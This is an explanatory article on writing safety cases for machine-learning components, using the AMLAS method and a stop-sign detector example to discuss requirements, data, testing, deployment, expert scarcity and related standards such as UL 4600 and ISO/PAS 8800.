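# Building safety cases for machine-learning components without depending on a few experts

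## What a safety case for a learned component is, and why few people can write one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, air traffic control and medical devices, often because a standard or a regulator requires one. The standard is "acceptably safe" because no system is free of risk. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies counted a system as safe when its risk (how often harm occurs, combined with how bad the harm is) falls below the level that society will tolerate in that setting.

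A growing number of these systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Examples include software that spots pedestrians in a car's camera feed and software that marks suspected cancer on a tissue scan. Few engineers can write a safety case for such a part, and an organisation that needs a safety case may depend on one or two people who can. Following a small case from top to bottom gives some idea of what those people have to know.

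### A stop-sign detector, argued in three levels

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the example of a self-driving car whose camera must detect stop signs. The example illustrates AMLAS, the University of York's six-stage method for building safety cases for learned components.

Safety is a property of the whole car, so the detector alone is neither safe nor unsafe. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of a 2024 expert seminar, even calls a "safety metric for ML" a contradiction. The top claim in the detector's safety case is therefore only that it satisfies the safety requirements the car's engineers have assigned to it. A claim here is a statement that is true or false and needs support.

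Those requirements start from how the car must perform on the road, such as how many stop signs it may miss in a thousand miles. One yardstick is a careful and competent human driver. The engineers then work out what the detector must do, using the number of signs the car will pass, the number of video frames in which each sign appears, the car's top speed and its braking on a bad surface. In the York example they arrive at three system safety requirements, with illustrative figures. The detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames once the car is within 80 metres. It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. None of these requirements refers to machine learning, so a team could hold a hand-written program to the same figures.

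In simplified form, the argument then runs:

- **Top level.** The detector satisfies the three requirements in the conditions where the car will drive. Engineers call those conditions (road types, weather, light) the operational design domain.
- **Middle level.** The engineers have correctly translated the three requirements into a measurable property of the trained model, which is the ML safety requirement, and the model has that property. Here the property is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. That score, between 0 and 1, combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how closely it locates them. The model must reach it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign.
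- **Bottom level.** Domain experts reviewed the translation and found it valid. The model scored at least 0.90 on images it had never met. Those images represent the roads in question, and the people who gathered them worked independently of the people who built the model.

Evidence sits beneath the bottom level: the review record, the test results, and a written justification of the choice of images.

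Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a standard way to draw such an argument as a diagram of linked boxes. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation with three kinds of element. The same case is written as follows.

| In words | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The detector satisfies its three requirements | Goal | Claim |
| The roads, weather and light in which it will work | Context | Part of the claim's wording |
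| The car's hazard analysis found every requirement that falls on the detector | Assumption | Part of the argument's wording |
| Show that the translation is right and that the model meets the translated target | Strategy | Argument |
| The model scores at least 0.90 across the listed conditions | Goal | Claim |
| Results on images the model has never met | Solution | Evidence |

The notations differ most in the fourth row. A GSN strategy describes how the author splits a goal into smaller ones, and the author gives the reason for the split in a separate justification box. In a CAE argument, the author has to state why the lower claims support the upper one. An author can fill in either diagram neatly and still have a bad argument.

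### Training data in place of a specification

The detector comes from supervised learning. People collect images and label them by hand, drawing a box round each sign and naming its type. This gives a training set of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image (a single high-definition frame is over six million numbers) and y is its label. We assume that some unknown function f links the two, so that y = f(x), and training searches for a function h that approximates f. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, of which there may be millions, to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training examples. Safety depends on how h behaves on images that nobody has labelled, and a low training loss does not guarantee that h will be accurate on those.

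Developers therefore keep several sets of data apart. They train and tune the model on development data. They compare the finished candidates on internal test data. Verification data comes last, from people outside the development team, and the model meets it only after the developers have judged it fit for release. The separation matters because a team that picks the best of fifty candidates on one set of images will tend to pick one that was lucky on those images. Verification data also has a different make-up. Paterson and colleagues want its collectors to think like adversaries and load it with realistic hard cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. (The vocabulary is a trap for newcomers. "Validation data" in machine learning is the part of the development data that developers use for tuning. In safety engineering, validation means checking that the team built the right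 system.)

Safety engineers traditionally follow the V-model. They break the system's requirements into a written specification for each part (the left arm of the V), then test each part against its specification (the right arm). According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. No document describes what a stop sign looks like at dusk behind a branch, and the examples can never cover every situation. The six environmental features in the York example give 1,728 combinations, even without varying the road layout or the speed of the car. Engineers have to assume that the model's behaviour varies smoothly between the examples, and this assumption is hard to defend for some learning algorithms.

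Testers can't try every input to ordinary software either, but they have a theory of how it goes wrong, which guides them to the inputs worth trying. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that learned models have no comparable theory. They also describe a "semantic gap" between the features an engineer thinks about and the ones a model uses. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A tester working from the written task would have had no particular reason to vary the snow.

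Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model has some property, can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not change the model's output. As of 2025, however, Paterson and colleagues judged that it did not scale to many of the networks that industry uses. That leaves testing, which also has limits. The National Academies compared a common ceiling for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, with the best image classifier they cited, which was right 97% of the time on a standard benchmark. To support a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing alone, with the usual 95% confidence, a team would need about three billion representative trials without a failure.

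So engineers accept an imperfect component and compensate for it with radar, lidar, or many looks at the same sign. This is why the York example can require success in only 95% of frames. But whoever writes the safety case then has to notice when errors are not independent and account for how they combine. If misses in separate frames were independent, the chance of missing a sign ten frames running would be about one in ten trillion. Fog or a dirty lens spoils all ten frames together, so the true chance could be many orders of magnitude higher.

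### What makes a case credible

A safety case is credible when a competent reader who did not write it has good reason to accept its top claim. The reader needs sound inference, sufficient evidence, explicitly stated assumptions, and some assurance that an outsider has tried to refute the argument.

Sound inference means that the lower claims, if true, support the upper one. This is easy to get wrong, as the middle level of the York example shows. The model's score depends on how far the predicted box overlaps the true box in the image, whereas the safety requirement limits the error in metres on the road. Paterson and colleagues propose to show that a box poor enough to fail the score would also break the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that an error beyond 1.2 metres would produce a failing score. This is probably a slip of wording, but a box can pass the score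 and still break the limit. Suppose the car judged a sign's distance from the size of its box. For a sign 80 metres away, a centred box with half the correct area would have an overlap score of 0.5, a common pass mark, but the car would place the sign about 113 metres away.

Evidence has to be relevant as well as plentiful. In the York example, the car will drive in Britain, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team has to remove signs that British roads do not use and show that the two cameras perform comparably. The team also finds too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. A test score on synthetic rain cannot show whether the synthetic rain is good enough.

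Stating assumptions lets later readers see what to re-examine when something changes. One stated assumption in the York example is that the car's hazard analysis found every requirement that falls on the detector. Paterson and colleagues describe a case where this kind of assumption failed. A team had used AMLAS for an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, and in deployment a hazard emerged that the design-stage analysis had missed. The tool could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the tissue. The team went back to its hazard analysis.

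Safety cases need outside challenge because authors favour arguments they already believe. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners about assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. All 19 relied on some form of review. Twelve had also used defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. One of the twelve recalled a team that had written a safety case for every release of its product. The first time the team looked for doubts, it found about 25 problems it had never seen, and about a dozen of them had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, with no comparison group, but it suggests that a case examined only by its author may contain problems the author has missed.

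The National Academies recommend separating the verification team early and having it write its own data requirements. They also suggest having several teams develop requirements independently, because agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are valid. An organisation with only one expert cannot do any of this properly.

### Why the skill is scarce

The stop-sign case draws on safety engineering for the hazard analysis and the structure of the argument, on machine learning for the score and the separation of data, and on knowledge of roads for the grades of fog and the ways signs get damaged. The National Academies found "minimal interaction" between the safety-engineering and machine-learning communities and named their differing methods, standards and cultures as the fundamental challenge. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes two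 members of the National Academies committee. Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that safety engineers restrict the conditions of use to get the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere.

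A team can pool its members' knowledge. Paterson and colleagues report that clinicians, developers and safety engineers jointly defined what would count as unsafe treatment in the safety case for the AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis. But a team still needs someone who can see when a fact from one field invalidates a claim in another, as when correlation between frames invalidates a calculation of how often signs are missed. A road expert who knows about fog and a statistician who knows about independence may each assume the other has dealt with the problem.

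Much of this skill is also judgement that nobody wrote down. A finished case gives a number, such as 0.90, and perhaps a line of justification. It seldom records the alternatives, such as 0.93 or a different number of fog grades, or the doubts the author considered and dropped. A newcomer who studies finished cases therefore learns how they are structured but little about how to choose. There is no textbook to consult either. Paterson and colleagues list among their open questions how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the criteria for data.

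The evidence on how few people have this skill is mostly indirect. In 2025 the National Academies called for graduate courses and curricula that combine machine-learning design with systems safety, security and human–machine cooperation. Jonathan How of MIT, another committee member, said in the webinar Frueh covered that industry could also retrain its existing engineers. This is expert opinion that the supply is inadequate, and it doesn't include a count of people with the skill.

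The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that firms that check AI systems for others reported difficulty hiring people with the full range of skills needed. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people. The roadmap also acknowledges that it is unclear which combination of skills the work requires, and proposes a consortium whose tasks include developing a competence framework. A year later, techUK's *One year on* reported that BCS, the professional body for IT, was chairing the consortium. This evidence concerns AI assurance in general, most of which involves no safety case.

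*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews a neighbouring field, where more than 120 papers found that even practitioners whose job is responsible AI also often lack the expertise and training to do it well. Machine-learning skill alone is less scarce. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) estimates that the number of people with research-level skill at firms that sell machine-learning consulting is in the low thousands, and describes them as a way to expand technical assurance work. Those people could test a model, but the estimate doesn't cover whether they could write a hazard analysis.

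The best clue to the size of the safety-case community comes from Diemert and colleagues, who withheld exact counts whenever two or fewer interviewees had raised a topic, because the community is "relatively small" and colleagues might recognise a person from an opinion. None of these sources includes a count of the people who can write a safety case for a learned component. That group is presumably smaller than either the safety or the machine-learning community, since its members must come from the overlap of the two and the communities seldom talk, but how much smaller is unknown.

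### When the one expert leaves

Retirement is one way to lose such a person. Seven of the 19 practitioners whom Diemert and colleagues interviewed had worked for more than 35 years. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field, but it is still a concern.

The loss of a safety case's author is easy to underrate because the files remain. Suppose the author of the stop-sign case resigns, and six months later the supplier changes the camera. She wrote that the old camera was "comparable" to the one that took the test images, but didn't specify in what respect. She may have checked noise in low light and ignored lens glare, with or without a good reason. Her successors can either repeat the work or rely on a sentence they can't interpret.

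Software updates raise the same difficulty. In the York example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software library, which stores the model's parameters at lower precision and may reduce its accuracy. Any competent engineer can rerun the tests. But if the score in fog drops from 0.93 to 0.91, which still passes, deciding whether the drop matters takes someone who knows how much margin the rest of the argument had. Such changes continue as the system evolves, and six of the interviewees said one reason to write a case is to have a "live" model that the team keeps up to date.

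When the expert resigns, the organisation also loses the only person who can judge a contractor's safety case, answer a regulator's follow-up question or train a replacement. Her own safety case probably still contains whatever she overlooked, because nobody else was able to challenge it. A new hire with the general skill, if the organisation can find one, will have to reconstruct the reasons behind this particular case from whatever the expert wrote down.

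## Writing the method as stages, tasks and records

Along with an expert's finished argument, her successors need to know which tasks produced it, in what order, who took part and what each person wrote down. AMLAS lists these things for a learned component, so an organisation doesn't have to write its own list from scratch. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first version and has 17 numbered activities in six stages. The 2025 journal version by Paterson and colleagues has 18 because it divides deployment into four activities instead of three.

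Engineers carry out the activities alongside development and return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. Each activity uses and produces artefacts, which are the documents, data sets, logs and results that the method requires and the safety case cites. In the last activity of every stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, a reusable piece of safety argument with blanks for the facts of one system. The counts below include this last activity, but the table does not describe it.

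| Stage | Tasks | What goes in | What comes out | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping (2 activities) | Decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Requirements allocated to the component | System safety engineers, developers, domain experts |
| 2. Requirements (3) | Turn those into measurable properties of the model; validate the translation | Allocated requirements; system and environment descriptions | ML safety requirements; validation results | Safety engineers, developers, domain experts |
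| 3. Data (4) | Specify, gather and check the data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results | Developers, labellers, domain experts, separate collectors for verification data |
| 4. Learning (3) | Train candidate models, test them, choose one | ML safety requirements; development data; internal test data | The model; development log; internal test results | Developers, with a safety engineer for the choice |
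| 5. Verification (2) | Test the model on unseen data; prove properties where possible | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results; justification of the verification data | Verifiers independent of the developers |
| 6. Deployment (3 or 4) | Check the model on its real hardware and inside the system; arrange monitoring | The model; system and environment descriptions; platform specification | Log of assumptions; platform validation report; integration test plan and results | Integration engineers, safety engineers, the operator |

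AMLAS rarely assigns a task to a named role, so the last column is partly inferred from what each task involves. An in-house method should put actual names there.

It should also settle on one version of AMLAS. Both versions label their artefacts with letters, but "DD" is a log of the model's predicted errors in the 2021 version and a log of deployment assumptions in the 2025 version. The 2021 version also contains mistakes. Its description of Activity 17, which should produce the deployment argument, repeats the inputs and outputs of Activity 14, which produces the verification argument. An expert will see at once what was meant, but a beginner may file the wrong records, so the in-house copy should correct such mistakes and use names instead of letters.

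### Scoping starts from the hazards

Before choosing any machine-learning measure, system safety engineers work out how a wrong output could hurt someone. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues describe three ways. The detector can miss a sign, so the car enters a junction at speed. It can report a sign that isn't there, so the car brakes for no reason and another car runs into it. Or it can put a real sign in the wrong place, so a sign meant only for traffic leaving a motorway could make the car stop on the main carriageway.

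Each of the three system safety requirements (detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, false reports in under 1% of frames, position within 1.2 metres) controls one of these failures.

This stage needs a description of the whole car because whoever sets the 1% limit has to know how the car's decision software works. At 30 frames a second (a common camera rate, but not one from the York example), a detector that only just met the limit would report a false stop sign about every three seconds. That is tolerable only if the software waits for several frames to agree before it brakes.

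Hawkins and colleagues apply the same reasoning to backup components and to people. A second, conventional sensor or a human who checks the output may reduce what the learned component has to achieve. But people tend to over-trust automated advice, and the requirement has to allow for that. In cancer screening, for example, the team must record how far an independent clinician scrutinises the output. Paterson and colleagues consider it essential that safety engineers and developers work out these descriptions together, because one group's unstated assumption can invalidate the safety case.

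### Why a score of 0.90 does not guarantee 95%

In the second stage, the team turns the three requirements into a target mean average precision of 0.90. What that figure covers depends on how engineers compute it.

The detector attaches a confidence to every box it draws. Engineers choose a threshold, and the car treats a box as a sign only if its confidence is above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of real signs that the detector finds. It usually also lowers precision, the share of its reported signs that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves through its whole range:

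AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Here p(r) is the precision at recall r. The "mean" is an average over object types, and stop signs are the only type in this case.

Suppose a detector makes no false reports but never finds 10% of the signs, whatever the threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90 and 0 beyond that, so its average precision is exactly 0.90. It passes, even though it can find at most 90% of signs and the car needs 95%.

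The score also doesn't guarantee that a detector meets the false-detection limit. A detector with a precision of 0.90 at every level of recall also scores 0.90, yet one in ten of its reports is false. If every test frame contained one real sign, the detector would produce about 11 false reports per 100 frames when set to find every sign. On real roads most frames contain no stop sign, and the score doesn't determine how many false reports those frames would produce.

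Distance is a further gap. Unless the team restricts the test images, the score pools signs at 10 metres with signs at 75, and a model can earn most of its marks on the near ones. The car needs the far ones in order to brake comfortably. (The mismatch between overlap in the image and metres on the road, described earlier, is a separate problem again.)

Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that a model which meets the 0.90 threshold also meets the three system requirements. They also write that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. In the learning stage of the York example, the team goes back to comparing models directly on missed signs and false detections.

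Doing this from the start would be simpler. The ML safety requirements would then be a miss rate for signs within 80 metres, a false-detection rate per frame and a limit on position error, all at the threshold the car will use. Developers could keep mean average precision as a summary for their own use.

The model must also reach its target across the 1,728 combinations of conditions. They come from four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage.

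The requirement that the model meet its score "over the features and ranges of variability" could mean that each combination needs its own score or that one pooled score is enough. A written method has to specify which reading applies, because the results can differ greatly. If a tenth of the test images show heavy fog, a model that scores 0.97 on the rest and 0.30 in fog still averages 0.90 across all images.

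Domain experts set these ranges, and someone then has to validate the translation. Under AMLAS, usually either experts review the documents, or engineers simulate a system that obeys the ML safety requirements and watch what happens in a set of driving scenarios. Simulation suits this example because a simulated vehicle whose detector scores exactly 0.90 by missing every tenth sign would soon drive through a junction.

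### Data, and the reasons for choosing it

The data stage has more activities than any other before deployment, and it leaves the most records. The team writes data requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance** is how well the data match the place of use. In the York example, every sign in the images must be one found on British roads.
- **Completeness** is coverage of the listed conditions. The team needs samples of "each viable combination", so someone has to decide which of the 1,728 are viable and write down why.
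- **Accuracy** is mostly a matter of labels. Every box must enclose the entire sign, even when something hides part of it.
- **Balance** is the mix of examples. The team wants equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code.

The team then checks the data against the requirements and records what it did about each shortfall. It had too few examples of several wildlife warning signs, so it merged them into one class. It had too many speed-limit signs, so it used only some of them. These are reasonable repairs for a stop-sign detector, but a later team that wanted to reuse the data for a detector of wildlife signs would need to know about the merger. (The York record also describes training labellers to mark partly hidden *vehicles*, when the requirement concerns signs. A reviewer should look for this kind of mismatch.)

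Data with equal numbers of each sign can still be unbalanced in other respects. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney injury, for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. They also cite a study of eye scans in which three specialists settled each label first by majority vote and later by discussing their disagreements. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the labels they had discussed. Two teams could therefore both truthfully record that "three specialists labelled the images" and have data of quite different quality.

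Two records deal with such questions. The justification report explains why data that meet the requirements should be good enough to produce a safe model. The data generation log records the decisions made while collecting, cleaning and adding to the data, and the reasons for them. If the person who wrote the stop-sign case had noted in the log which properties of the two cameras she compared, her successors wouldn't have to guess what she meant by "comparable".

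Developers must not see the verification data. If they see an image that failed, they can usually find a model that handles it, but that model may still fail on similar images. One of the two manufacturers in the NHS Digital review discussed below accepted the principle but called it "tricky", because extra data are hard to get. A small organisation may have to buy the verification data or borrow them from a partner.

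### Choosing between models that all pass

In the fourth stage the developers train candidate models and record their main choices in a development log. In the York example they pick YOLO, a widely used object detector, because others have used it in driving. They start from a network trained for a self-driving truck, reasoning that roads look similar from the truck and from their own vehicle. That reasoning could be wrong, since a truck's camera may sit much higher, but a reader can see it in the log and object.

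Training involves chance, so the team ends up with many models, several of which meet the requirements. Some miss fewer signs and others report fewer false ones. The team discards any model that another beats on both counts and chooses among the rest. This is a safety decision because it depends on how much worse a missed sign is than a needless stop, which may differ between a quiet country road and a busy city street. Developers shouldn't make this decision alone, so the table adds a safety engineer to this stage.

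If no candidate passes, the team goes back to an earlier stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that fails more often in bright sunlight, so the team collects more sunlit images.

### How much testing is enough

In the verification stage, every ML safety requirement needs at least one test or proof. Verification should be more independent for more critical components, starting with separate data, then separate people and, for the most critical components, separate organisations.

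One of the York tests adds artificial fog to the images until the model fails. In an illustrative graph, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog setting passes 0.5. The result is useful only if someone can say how thick fog at that setting would be on a road. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar complaint about mathematical proofs of robustness. A user who knows that a model tolerates small changes in pixel values still knows little about how it will perform in rain.

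AMLAS leaves the amount of testing for the team to justify, so a written method needs a rule for it. Suppose the team wants to support the claim that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of trials. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials would be at most 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 0.05:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

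The team therefore needs 299 independent trials without a single failure. If it wants to allow one failure, it needs 473.

The zero-failure test often rejects good models. A detector with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. The team may then be tempted to retest on a fresh set, but a detector that fails in exactly 1% of trials, and so breaks the requirement, also has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The team therefore has to fix the number of trials and the number of permitted failures before it starts.

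Making the trials independent is the hard part, because fog or a dirty lens spoils successive frames together. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames cover about ten seconds of video from one stretch of road, so they are closer to one independent trial than to 299.

The same problem affects the York requirement of 95%. Its wording could mean 95% of all frames pooled together or 95% of the frames for each sign. Suppose a car passes 20 signs, each visible for the same number of frames. It detects 19 of them in every frame but never detects the other, a stop sign, and drives through it. Its detection rate over all frames is 95%, so it meets the requirement under the first interpretation but not the second.

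An example from Hawkins and colleagues depends on the same point. A pedestrian detector is right in 80% of frames, and the system compensates by taking a majority vote over several successive frames. With five independent frames, the vote would be right about 94% of the time. If the frames always succeed or fail together, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than a single frame. Real frames fall between these two cases, so the team has to measure how strongly errors are correlated across frames.

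A better unit of testing is the whole approach to a sign. If a car makes 299 approaches to different signs, on different days and roads, and recognises every sign in time, the team can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1% per approach, but only for the mix of conditions it sampled. To support the same claim separately for each of the 1,728 combinations, it would need 1,728 × 299 = 516,672 approaches. No team will run that many, so the team will group the conditions and argue that the model behaves alike within each group. That argument belongs in the verification record.

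The calculation is also valid only if the trials are typical of the road, but AMLAS verification data contain a larger share of hard cases than the road does. A team therefore needs a representative sample to estimate a failure rate and a hard set to find where the model fails. If it mixes the two, the resulting percentage is not the failure rate for either set.

### Putting the model in the car

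The two versions of AMLAS differ most on deployment. In the 2021 version, the team integrates the model, tests it in realistic scenarios and completes the argument. The main record is the log of erroneous behaviour, in which the team predicts the model's mistakes and plans how the system will respond. For example, a pedestrian who passes behind a parked van may be missing from the detector's output for a few frames. Because people don't suddenly cease to exist, the system can be designed to ignore short gaps.

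The 2025 version begins with a log of deployment assumptions about the computer, the sensors, the software libraries and the kinds of input the model is expected to receive. The team then checks the real platform against the log, tests the integrated component and completes the argument. This catches problems such as the lower-precision library in the stop-sign car, but the method no longer includes a log of predicted errors. An in-house method can easily keep both logs, since the assumptions log covers changes around the model and the error log covers the model's own mistakes.

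Both versions require monitoring in use. Paterson and colleagues divide it into online monitoring, which checks the component's performance as it runs and can trigger a fallback, and offline monitoring, which watches for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements out of date. Online monitoring is hard because a car on the road has no hand-drawn boxes to compare with its own, so it can't compute its average precision. It needs a substitute, such as disagreement between the camera and a map of known signs. Paterson and colleagues list the design of such monitoring as an open question. Every later update, including a retrained model, goes through the deployment stage again.

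### What two manufacturers did in practice

A review from NHS Digital, then the technology body of England's health service, gives some idea of how far ordinary practice is from this. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) took two manufacturers of medical software through AMLAS stage by stage, in three one-hour workshops each. Manufacturer A's software acts as a second reader of mammograms. Manufacturer B's software predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that the company's staff can coach them.

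Both manufacturers understood the idea of starting from the whole system and already had much of the paperwork that the scoping stage needs. But neither explicitly derived requirements for its model from safety requirements on the wider system. They inferred safety from performance figures instead. Manufacturer A said that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", though it added that overall safety depended on more than metrics. Manufacturer B wanted no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death. It also wanted an area under the curve above 0.80, which means a more than 80% chance that the model ranks a random patient who will need unplanned care above a random patient who won't.

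That last target is close to a safety requirement because it specifies a harm. The 0.80 target is not, since a model could reach it overall and still do little better than chance for patients with a rare condition. It also doesn't set the threshold for calling a patient, so it doesn't limit how many people at risk will get no call.

The review covered only two companies and was not independent of AMLAS. Its authors include one of AMLAS's authors and staff of two health-technology companies, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the review. Its conclusion that AMLAS has "clear utility" in healthcare therefore deserves some caution. The finding about metrics is more persuasive, because both companies had products in use or ready for use and had still left out the step that the rest of the method depends on.

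Laher and colleagues call for guidance on linking the component's scope and metrics to the safety of the wider system. The most useful guidance would probably be a fully worked example. For the mammogram reader, it could start from the hazard that nobody calls back a woman who has cancer. The system requirement might be that the human and the software together miss no more cancers than two human readers do now. How well the software must perform then depends on whether it misses the same cancers as the human, which an overall detection rate doesn't show. The ML safety requirement would therefore need to specify a detection rate for the cancers that human readers tend to miss, with separate figures for each type of scanner and each group of patients for whom performance might differ.

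The companies in the workshops also wanted to know when a clinician must take part, because clinicians' time is scarce. They thought software should fill in most of the logs. Manufacturer B warned that its engineers might see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job, and suggested that a project owner map the process so that engineers log only the most important changes. AMLAS also places most of the duty for safe deployment on the manufacturer, although a hospital that installs the software has to share it. The NHS has since published a healthcare supplement to AMLAS.

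### Other starting points

AMLAS covers only one component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. It mainly addresses supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say that generative models such as chatbots are not their main concern. York's companion method for the system around the component is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated in July 2026. An organisation could also build its method on one of three other documents.

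The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, published a list of objectives known as SCSC-153B. An objective is an outcome that the team must demonstrate, such as "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." Each comes with a discussion and some possible approaches, but the team chooses its own process and form of argument. The club compared its list with AMLAS and found that it covered the same topics. The club released a newer version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), in February of that year, but the web page of the responsible group, *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, still presents version 3, so a newcomer could easily start from the older one.

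ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready.

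ISO PAS 8800 is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first parts of a new ISO 8800 series as projects: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Both are at an early stage. Beginners may get more immediate help from a companion document, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a project that began in June 2026.

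UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers the safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contained long lists of prompts, which are topics for the safety case to consider. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the safety researcher Philip Koopman has called the approach goal-based, in contrast to traditional, prescriptive safety standards. The learned component is a small part of what the standard covers. In a 2019 draft examined by the Safety Critical Systems Club, training data came under one of 13 sections, alongside others on maintenance, networks and interaction with road users. The third edition is still the most recent, and engineers still build on it, as in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026).

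| Basis | What the team gets | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Ordered activities, named records, argument patterns | One learned component, in any industry | 2021 guidance; 2025 journal version |
| SCSC objectives | Outcomes to demonstrate, with possible approaches | Autonomous systems in any industry | Version 4, February 2024 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety-related properties to support a claim | AI in series-production road vehicles | In force since December 2024; under revision |
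| UL 4600 | Topics that the safety case must address | Vehicles that drive without supervision | Third edition, 2023 |

The four are compatible. A car maker could take its tasks from AMLAS, use UL 4600 to look for gaps in the case for the whole vehicle, and keep a table that links its records to ISO/PAS 8800. With that table, the maker would only have to revise the links and perhaps a few tasks when the new ISO series arrives, rather than the whole method.

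### Steps or objectives for an inexperienced team

Objectives suit people who already know how to meet them. An experienced engineer who reads the objective about inputs inconsistent with the training data will think of snow, a cracked lens and a new design of sign, and will have a view on how to detect each and when to stop looking. A beginner may not know what would satisfy the objective. The club acknowledges that its document uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and it expects users to justify how they have interpreted them. That is reasonable to ask of an expert, but an inexperienced team lacks the judgement to do it. The document also leaves staff competence to the organisation using it.

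AMLAS shows beginners where to start and what to do next. Each task comes with a list of what it needs and a record to produce, and a manager can see whether the record exists. The *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also offers a prototype tool that leads users through the activities, assembles the safety case as they go and shows how much remains.

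The danger is that people complete the steps without doing the thinking. The two NHS manufacturers had most of the documents for the scoping stage but had not made the connection those documents are meant to support. The York example has an entry for every stage, yet a detector can meet its performance target while never finding one sign in ten. Judged by completed steps, both would have appeared well under way. AMLAS is also less prescriptive than it looks. Many of its claims are that something is "sufficient", but it seldom specifies how much is enough.

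The choice between steps and objectives rests more on reasoning than on data. None of these sources compares inexperienced teams that follow steps with similar teams that work from objectives. The club judged in 2022 that its objectives were not yet "proven through use". Paterson and colleagues report applications of AMLAS in healthcare, in a satellite system for wildfire alerts and in an emergency-braking system called SMIRK, but they are still evaluating whether it produces clear safety cases.

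That reasoning favours steps, provided that each step also has an objective that decides when it is finished. For the task of validating the stop-sign requirements, an in-house instruction might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Validate the ML safety requirements |
| Who | A safety engineer who did not write them, a developer and a road expert |
| What goes in | The three system safety requirements, the ML safety requirements, and the descriptions of the car and its environment |
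| Steps | Describe the worst detector that would still pass the ML safety requirements. Check it against each system requirement, in each group of conditions. |
| Record | The detectors considered, the calculations, and each reviewer's objections with the replies |
| Finished when | The reviewers can explain why any model that passes the ML safety requirements would also meet all three system requirements |
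| Otherwise | Rewrite the ML safety requirements and repeat |

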